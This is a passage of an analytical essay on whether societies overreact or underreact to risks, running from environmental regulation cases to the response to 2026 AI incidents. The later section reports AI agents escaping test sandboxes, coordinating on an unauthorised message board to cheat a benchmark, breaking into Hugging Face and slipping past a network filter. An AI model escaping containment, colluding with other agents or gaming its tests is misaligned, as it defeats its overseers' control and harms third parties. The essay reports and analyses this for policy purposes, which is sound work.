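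The lists also mix different kinds of claim. *The Doomsday Cult* quotes a 2018 warning, attributed to Greta Thunberg, that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The warning set a deadline for action but didn't say when extinction would follow. Yet The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* reports that when 2023 arrived, activists including Charlie Kirk pointed out that everyone was still here.

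In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls that the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Morgenthau's credibility suffered as the years passed without one. Mueller jokes that forecasters who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade protect themselves better, because if everyone survives they can claim to have been 90% right.

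He has a point, because one outcome barely tests such a forecast. Someone who initially thought the true risk was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should still put 48% on the higher figure after surviving the decade. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating a probability helps people use a warning, but it also makes a bad forecaster harder to identify. The remedy is to ask the same person for probabilities on many nearer events. If the forecasts are accurate, about five of every fifty events given a 10% chance should happen.

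Mueller's examples are less convincing as false alarms. He approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If fear of nuclear war helped governments restrain themselves, the people who spread that fear may have helped prevent one. This is another example of the preparedness paradox, since we can't tell from the absence of a war whether the warnings were false alarms or helped prevent it.

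A field's own record of predictions is more relevant than Ehrlich's. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. Testing this would require counting all their predictions, including those that underestimated how fast AI would advance.

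The public doesn't seem to have stopped listening to warnings about AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that such warnings have circulated for years, especially since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and that interviewers still receive them with "wide-eyed credulity". This is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Most of those warnings set no deadline that has since passed, so people may not regard them as false alarms.

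It is also unclear whether reminders of old failures persuade anyone who wasn't already sceptical. An experiment could test this by showing a list of failed predictions to a random half of a group before everyone reads the same new warning. If the reminders work, people who saw the list should be less worried than those who didn't. Testing whether they are also less careful would require giving both halves a decision with money at stake, as LeClerc and Joslyn did.

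## How often responses were too strong or too weak

People remember Ehrlich's predicted famines and the unsent letter before Three Mile Island because they make good stories, so neither can show whether overreaction or neglect is more common. Answering that question requires reviewing many cases. Several researchers have tried, but most started with lists that someone had compiled to support an argument.

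### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say it leads governments to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim by collecting examples for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them in a handful of works on unfounded scares.

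They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies, then by national agencies, and used individual studies only if there were no such reviews.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
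| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in humans. The maize decision came from officials' fear of another severe outbreak of a crop disease. The disease did return but caused much less damage, probably because of the weather.

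Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But their count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often regulators overreact. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would be 41%. The count also leaves out overreactions to real dangers. Love Canal is correctly listed as a real risk, but moving hundreds of families who lived farther from the site may still have cost more than it was worth.

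Hansen and Tickner's method also doesn't count overreactions by the public. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class the case as an unregulated alarm. But uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

Hansen and Tickner argue that even the saccharin warning label was not an overreaction, because regulators in 1977 could not have known that the cancer risk was specific to rats.

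The review weakens the critics' case in one respect. They chose these examples to show that regulators panic over nothing, but in nearly a third of them the danger was real. While preparing an earlier report, the agency also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

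Regulators can find a middle course between a ban and doing nothing, as they did with nitrites. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, but they can also form carcinogens. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture reduced the permitted amount and made producers add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks that reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of these carcinogens.

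### Warnings that went unheeded

The European Environment Agency has also collected cases in which the response was too weak. Its first volume, from 2001, contained 14 case studies of regulatory inaction, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added others, including one on leaded petrol.

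A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can take forty years to appear. Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims. The inspector's warning came too early to justify a ban, but by the mid-1960s there was enough evidence for strict controls, and the delay after that was an underreaction.

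The harm from leaded petrol was even more widespread. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead additive, some after violent hallucinations. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended further research into slower effects. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of that research. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, as companies removed lead from petrol and food cans, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78%.

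These cases show that neglect can do great harm, but not how common it is. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the first volume examined known hazards to see whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. Anyone who starts with a disaster and searches backwards will probably find a warning. The agency also has a position to defend, and its *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much evidence. The second volume is less one-sided, since five of its stories show the benefits of a quick response, according to PreventionWeb.

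Suppose regulators receive 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and act on half of them at random. On average, they will take 45 needless precautions and ignore five real dangers. A book could accurately document either set of cases without showing whether the regulators were too cautious. That depends on how likely a danger must be to justify a precaution. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, they should have acted on every warning, and all 50 decisions not to act were underreactions. If it is worth taking only above 20%, all 50 precautions were overreactions.

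Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers has the same problem. It compares two collections whose compilers had different aims.

### The price of a year of life

Comparing what safety measures cost per year of life saved is a more direct way to look for both mistakes. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. On these figures, moving money from the most expensive toxin controls to neglected medical care would save more lives at no extra cost.

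The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that the government had never put many of the expensive toxin rules into effect. Some of the high figures may therefore come from bad proposals that regulators sensibly rejected. Counting only years of life also leaves out the illness and damage to wildlife that toxin controls may prevent. The study is good evidence that some measures are very poor value, but weaker evidence that governments often choose them.

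### Whether Europe is more cautious than America

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, 2005) drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 and judged whether Europe or the United States had regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. The random sample avoided relying on famous examples such as genetically modified food, which is usually the reason many people believe that Europeans are more cautious about new technology than Americans.

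On average, there was no significant difference in strictness. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, but relative strictness did not change for most individual risks. Slides by Wiener on the OECD website give examples of how the pattern varied.

| Period | Europe more cautious | United States more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | Guns, marine environment | New drugs, ozone layer, nuclear power, endangered species, lead in petrol |
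| From the 1990s | Hormones in beef, genetically modified food, climate change, toxic chemicals | Mad cow disease, smoking, fine-particle air pollution, terrorism |

The differences in this table must depend partly on the particular risk, for example on who had already suffered from it and which industries a rule would hurt. A general national attitude to risk cannot explain them, because Europe was stricter about hormones in beef while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease, another danger from beef.

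This is the most representative of the comparisons because its sample is random, but it measures only how strict governments are relative to each other. Two governments with the same rule may both be overreacting or both be neglecting a danger. The United States acted on leaded petrol before Europe did, but about fifty years after the deaths in New Jersey.

### What governments do after a crisis

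*Policy Shock*, a book of case studies, examines responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they mostly chose cases in which regulation changed, because they wanted to know how it changed. The book therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules. They mention American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible exceptions, because these did not produce significant regulatory change. Congress also created a major programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

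Governments that do respond have many options besides stricter rules, though some responses are only cosmetic. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists replacing officials, collecting better information, raising penalties, relying on insurers, reorganising agencies and paying for research. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, which was costly. It also removed a long-standing conflict of interest by breaking up the agency that had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety.

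This variety makes "too strong" and "too weak" rather crude descriptions. A government can stop an entire industry for a few months without fixing the original fault, or prevent the next accident with a small change, as a letter about a stuck valve might have done in 1978.

### Sudden deaths and slow harm

Wiener's slides also list features of a crisis that may affect the response, including an identifiable victim, a villain, surprise and closeness to home. An accident may cause more scandal in a society that has become safer, because people compare it with what they are used to.

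Leaded petrol offers an unusually good comparison of responses to sudden and slow harm because the substance was the same in both cases. When five workers died suddenly, officials and the manufacturer stopped sales within months. The slow harm to millions of children had no single date and no obvious victims, and it continued for decades. The comparison is imperfect because doctors in 1925 were also much less certain about the effects of low doses than about the workers' poisoning.

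However, visible deaths do not guarantee an adequate response. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a safety law that year, but it left each inspector to decide what counted as safe. Explosions continued, and Congress passed a more detailed law in 1852. The *Sultana* later exploded and killed more than 1,000 people, but Congress did not create effective enforcement until 1871, when it set up a national inspection service with broad powers.

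The power of the affected industry matters too. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley (2016) argues that American agencies need a lot of information before they can regulate, so they wait when a technology is new. Meanwhile the industry grows, and by the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry has enough political influence to resist it. Hansen and Tickner write that agencies also delay because acknowledging a hazard invites people to ask why they didn't act sooner.

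An organised industry can also encourage an overreaction if the rule restricts a competitor. In 1865 the British Parliament limited road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The rules were meant for steam engines that could weigh over ten tons, and railway and horse-carriage interests had reason to welcome them. Parliament raised the limit to 14 miles an hour only in 1896, when engineers were already building much lighter cars.

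Dangers that have never caused a memorable disaster may be the easiest to neglect. Wiener calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons". Extreme risks matter relatively more as everyday life gets safer, but the public seldom demands action against something nobody has seen happen.

The best-supported pattern across these cases is that people neglect slow harm. Asbestos, smoking and leaded petrol all fit it, and each did far more harm than almost any sudden accident. The link between visible victims and overreaction is weaker, as the steamboats show. The features are also hard to separate, because slow harm usually has no identifiable victims and gives an industry time to organise.

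A more reliable test would start with a random list of risks, like the one Hammitt and colleagues used. One team could rate each risk for suddenness, visible victims and industry power. Another team, without seeing those ratings, could estimate whether the response had cost more than it was worth.

### Technologies that societies held back

Societies sometimes restrain a technology before it is widely used. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* lists examples, mostly to argue that a long halt to AI development would not require a worldwide police state. They include biological weapons, human genetic modification, geoengineering (which aims to cool the planet by methods such as reflecting sunlight), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The essay concludes that ordinary institutions can hold a technology back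 for about fifty years, though it notes that most technologies never face such limits.

Some of these technologies were less restricted than the essay suggests. Researchers have run several hundred challenge trials since 1980, but the essay describes them as almost non-existent. In 2025 a British government agency funded small outdoor geoengineering experiments, although the essay claims that opposition has prevented even research in that field. Objections from Saami leaders and environmental groups did lead Harvard scientists to cancel a balloon test in Sweden in 2021.

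The essay shows that restraint is possible, but not that it was wise. Few people would call the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons an overreaction. Its weakness was that it didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, and in 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

It is harder to judge whether the delay in running COVID-19 challenge trials was an overreaction. British researchers exposed 36 volunteers to the virus in 2021, after regulators had approved the first vaccines. Earlier trials might have saved many lives by speeding up approval, at a small risk to healthy young volunteers. But manufacturers also needed time to make the doses, and there was no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. The answer depends on how many weeks earlier trials would have saved.

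### Asilomar and rules designed to change

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had been hurt, but in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists in a published letter to postpone the most worrying experiments.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous were to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines for the research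 it funded.

Over the next few years, tests found that the standard laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. When researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The US National Institutes of Health repeatedly relaxed its guidelines for this research from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strict controls. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in the United States in 1982.

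James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later campaigned against the guidelines as unnecessary. But given what scientists knew in 1974, a short pause was a small burden to accept when nobody could yet estimate the danger. The stricter rules would have become an overreaction only if they had stayed in place after the reassuring results.

The guidelines on recombinant DNA research were easier to correct because they were not law. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s but passed none, so officials could revise the rules without a vote. The scientists the rules restricted also had the skill and motive to produce evidence for loosening them. This made the rules easier to correct, but it also let researchers judge their own work. The 1975 Asilomar meeting deliberately left out biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was developing with the same techniques.

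Recent proposals try to make such revision routine. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* proposes that regulators review each rule on a schedule and compare its results with their expectations. For extreme dangers, regulators would write out possible disasters in advance, since there may be no earlier accident to learn from. They would also plan for the possibility that people will evade a rule or turn against it. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, likewise wants regulators to build learning into their rules and watch for new risks that a precaution creates.

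Institutions may never revise a rule unless a review is scheduled. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) points out that rules are often hard to agree on, so institutions are reluctant to reopen them. But a scheduled review can become a formality. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. A companion proposal, *Evidence-First Regulation*, makes its review points nonbinding, so officials could read the evidence and leave the rule unchanged.

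Wiener's 2014 slides also suggest a permanent body to investigate accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for air crashes. It can recommend rules but not impose them, so it has no regulations of its own to defend. But it is slow. It took four years to trace the crash of TWA Flight 800 to the plane's fuel tank, long after the government had responded with measures against terrorism. The government did not require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008. An investigation can correct an early mistake only if the government is willing to withdraw its first response once it has the findings.

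## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Investigators spent four years examining the crash of TWA Flight 800, and evidence about leaded petrol accumulated over decades. The AI incidents of 2026 are only months old, so anyone judging the response, like the people who chose it, does not know how things will turn out. The incidents involved AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a series of actions on a computer with little or no human direction.

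### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped, exchanged messages without permission and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help in passing the test.

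The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent three investigators to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

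The known damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. METR did not assess how far the breach went, so this account comes mainly from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike check its findings.

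A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to raise their score, but they did not succeed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This makes the incident less sinister, but not clearly less dangerous, because people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

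As before Three Mile Island, people inside OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know the significance of what the team had seen, so OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing. Its monitoring did not expose the agents until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several chances to act. Passing on the May observation would have taken almost no effort, so failing to do it was an underreaction, like not sending the letter about the stuck valve.

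Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during evaluations, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's breaches began months before it disclosed them, so the announcements don't show that incidents became more common in July.

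It is more reasonable to suspect the whole industry after breaches at several companies than after a breach at one, because several breaches suggest that developers share a weakness in how they train or contain agents. If only OpenAI had lost control of its agents, the fault might have been in its own computers.

### The responses, from weakest to strongest

| Force | Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
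| Official questions | September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
| Official questions | By November | House Democrats asked five developers to report incidents within 48 hours |
| Voluntary promise | 29 September | Six companies signed an accord with the White House |
| Proposed law | 19 November | A leading House bill was rewritten to preserve stricter state laws |
| Company restraint | July and August | OpenAI locked away the main model involved and delayed training |
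| Company restraint | August | Anthropic paused some training and outside cyber tests |
| Company restraint | September | OpenAI paused more work and shelved a new model |
| Binding law | September | California enacted new AI laws |

Official inquiries included an Australian parliamentary hearing and requests for information from the European Union. These can uncover facts, but they don't require a company to change anything.

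The companies made the most immediate changes. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

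These pauses were short and dealt with the systems that had failed, so they look proportionate. The September incident suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, though OpenAI may have had good reason to trust them at the time. Companies also have an incentive to pause too little, because the developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while preventing a break-in also benefits other companies and the public.

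The White House accord asks more of the companies on paper. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

- The company monitors its models and tries to ensure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks whether the monitoring works.
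- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The second and fourth layers fit what went wrong at OpenAI, where one team's observation did not reach the right leaders. But the accord names no common auditor or standard test and creates no new legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

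The accord had no firm timetable until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The first deadline falls more than five months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Until it passes, the accord is a poor guide to how the companies have changed, because it is evidence only of what they have promised.

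### What had begun before July

Some apparent responses to the incidents had other origins. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main requirements, which vary with the size of the developer, include independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

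Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had already described Obernolte and Trahan's draft on 4 June, so the incidents did not inspire the bill, even though its timing suggests a quick reaction. The incidents may have helped it gain support, as Birkland's work on focusing events would predict.

An official confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that the agency had started it before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and Illinois was already working on its AI audit law before July. California normally stops accepting new bills in February, so the laws it enacted in September probably began as responses to something else, although legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session.

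Any count of new state laws also needs a baseline. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry association's tally that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Dozens of new laws in the second half of 2026 would therefore not be a sign of alarm.

An older law, California's SB 53, makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report "critical safety incidents". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes it as a model for New York and Illinois. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It may therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, which exposed some data but hurt nobody, even though regulators would want to learn from this sort of near miss.

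### What the midterm elections changed

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests. Both could be right, because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and an issue can matter to voters without changing how they vote.

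Voters acted more directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, passing more than 30 local ballot measures to restrict them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion in data centre capacity. Bans on that scale, driven by worries about electricity bills and land, might slow AI more than any safety rule, but they would not make test environments more secure.

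Congress now has stricter proposals to consider. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for enforceable safety standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Cantwell is likely to lead the committee responsible. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person.

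Her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the original would have stopped states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to blocking states even for three years, telling a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If rules are to change as regulators learn, such a freeze would come at the worst time. Companies reply that complying with fifty sets of rules is especially expensive for small firms.

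None of these bills can pass on Democratic votes alone. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. That would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

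Hashim expects a bill tougher than the original FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, partly because Trump might prefer signing it to losing again. National Law Review says gridlock is a real possibility and that comprehensive legislation may have to wait for "a major AI incident". Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some future committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

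### Whether the danger is being inflated

Michael Lind, a writer on American politics, argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) that the alarm has gone too far and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He wants governments to regulate what people do with AI in medicine, commerce or defence, since there is no single thing called AI to regulate. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agree that prosecutors already have the powers they need.

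Lind is right that a break-in is weak evidence for extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will be unable to control much more capable agents, and thinks July's events were twice as likely if this is true as if OpenAI was merely careless. That person should raise the estimate to about 18%. The incident is much stronger evidence that companies' testing was insecure, because the failure happened in that testing.

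Lind's remedy fits the incident less well. The agents were not doing a job in medicine or commerce when they broke into Hugging Face. American computer-crime law generally applies to people who intend to gain unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but a lawsuit compensates a victim after the damage, and a large company has little reason to change if the damage is limited. Trahan's liability bill would change existing law in roughly the way Lind allows for, so the two positions are closer than his headline suggests.

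Juan Londono, an analyst at the Cato Institute, complained of overreaction before any of these incidents became public. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, published in the Washington Examiner on 29 May 2026, he described a "textbook overcorrection" by officials. They had started to talk of regulating AI like a drug because they were alarmed by new models that could find and exploit software flaws. Londono thought the government should rely on its voluntary agreements with developers to test models before launch.

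Londono was responding to the fear that criminals would misuse the models, so the July break-ins did not prove the officials right. But they exposed a gap in his alternative, testing before launch. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to launch it, so such tests would have come too late or not at all. Londono also predicted that an administration that panicked in May would impose harsher rules as models improved, but in September it chose a voluntary accord.

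Nobody has produced a good estimate of what stricter rules would cost. Industry most readily uses a figure from CCIA, a technology trade group, which calculated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the calculation uses CCIA's own assumptions. Even a cost of $600 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than six percentage points. But the estimate covers many kinds of state AI law, so it can't show whether an audit or an incident report is worth the cost.

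Officials have also treated similar risks differently. California barred Waymo from freeways within days of its cars entering a construction zone, although nobody was hurt. A robotaxi company needs a permit that officials can restrict, whereas an American AI developer needs no licence to train or test a model. Cars can kill someone within seconds, which justifies part of the difference, but the federal response to the break-ins still looks mild by comparison.

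### Whether the response is too weak

Senators Mark Warner and Bernie Sanders are among those who think Washington has done too little. The Cato Institute reports that Sanders cited the local votes against data centres in calling for a national ban. Such a ban would slow the development of more powerful models, but existing computers could still run insecure tests. It would also hold back medical research and other uses unrelated to the break-ins. By Meyer's standard of less burdensome means, a national ban looks like an overreaction, even if Sanders is right that the present response is too weak.

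One of METR's investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The company could gain from sounding responsible or from making its models seem powerful, but the METR investigators took no payment from OpenAI and based their account on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions.

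The clearest gap is in how outsiders learn from incidents. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would cover only the agents' behaviour, not whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the planned repairs would work. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to have much deeper access, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. Such an investigation would be closer to how the National Transportation Safety Board handles an air crash.

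Mandatory incident reports and independent investigations would be a small burden compared with a ban or a long pause, and the break-ins had shown that companies could miss warnings for weeks. Leaving both measures voluntary therefore looks like an underreaction, even given what officials knew in September. Requiring approval for every new model is harder to judge, because it would be a much greater burden and nobody knows how well the examiners could predict what an agent will do.

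Another reason to act early is to avoid a worse reaction later. In the first half of 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Just Security that a large AI disaster could become the industry's "Chernobyl moment". They pointed to the slowdown in reactor building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and recommended light oversight, a national system for reporting incidents, and emergency plans.

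Their history overstates the role of the accidents, since American utilities stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. But the argument holds as long as there is some risk of a damaging backlash. If the disaster in the earlier example would also provoke an equally damaging overreaction, the 5% threshold for taking the precaution falls to 2.5%. However, anyone can use this reasoning to justify a rule by imagining a large enough backlash, so it works best for measures that would be useful anyway, such as incident reports.

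### Could AI companies inspect each other?

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, wants AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). He proposes in the Los Angeles Times that experts from each company inspect the others through a new independent body, which would begin with a few large firms working in the United States and then expand. The body would find and share knowledge about new risks and leave punishment to governments. Victor sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the model well but also has some attachment to it.

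Victor accepts that the model would be hard to copy. Companies won't want to lend their best engineers or let rivals see their secrets, and one firm that refuses to join could undermine the rest. He also thinks the incidents so far are probably not serious enough to push companies into copying it. The nuclear firms feared stricter regulation if they failed, but he doubts that American governments can still credibly threaten this. He wrote in September, before the election gave Democrats the power to demand documents and call executives to testify, which may have restored part of that threat.

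Competition is a bigger obstacle than he allows. Most American utilities in 1979 served their own territories, so an inspector from another utility was not competing for the same customers, whereas a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's unreleased models would work for a rival. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can close a reactor, and INPO's reports can affect a plant's insurance. A bad report on an AI company would carry less weight if nobody could stop the company from running its models.

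Lind objects to self-regulation on other grounds, arguing that most of the successful examples its supporters cite come from industries where little can go wrong. Nuclear power is an exception, and it is Victor's best answer to Lind. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticises a related plan for licensed private verifiers because companies would pay the people who assess them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that overrated their products before the financial crisis. This objection applies strongly to the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. It is weaker against a body like INPO, whose members fund it jointly and cannot switch to a more lenient inspector.

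### Preparing for agents that get out

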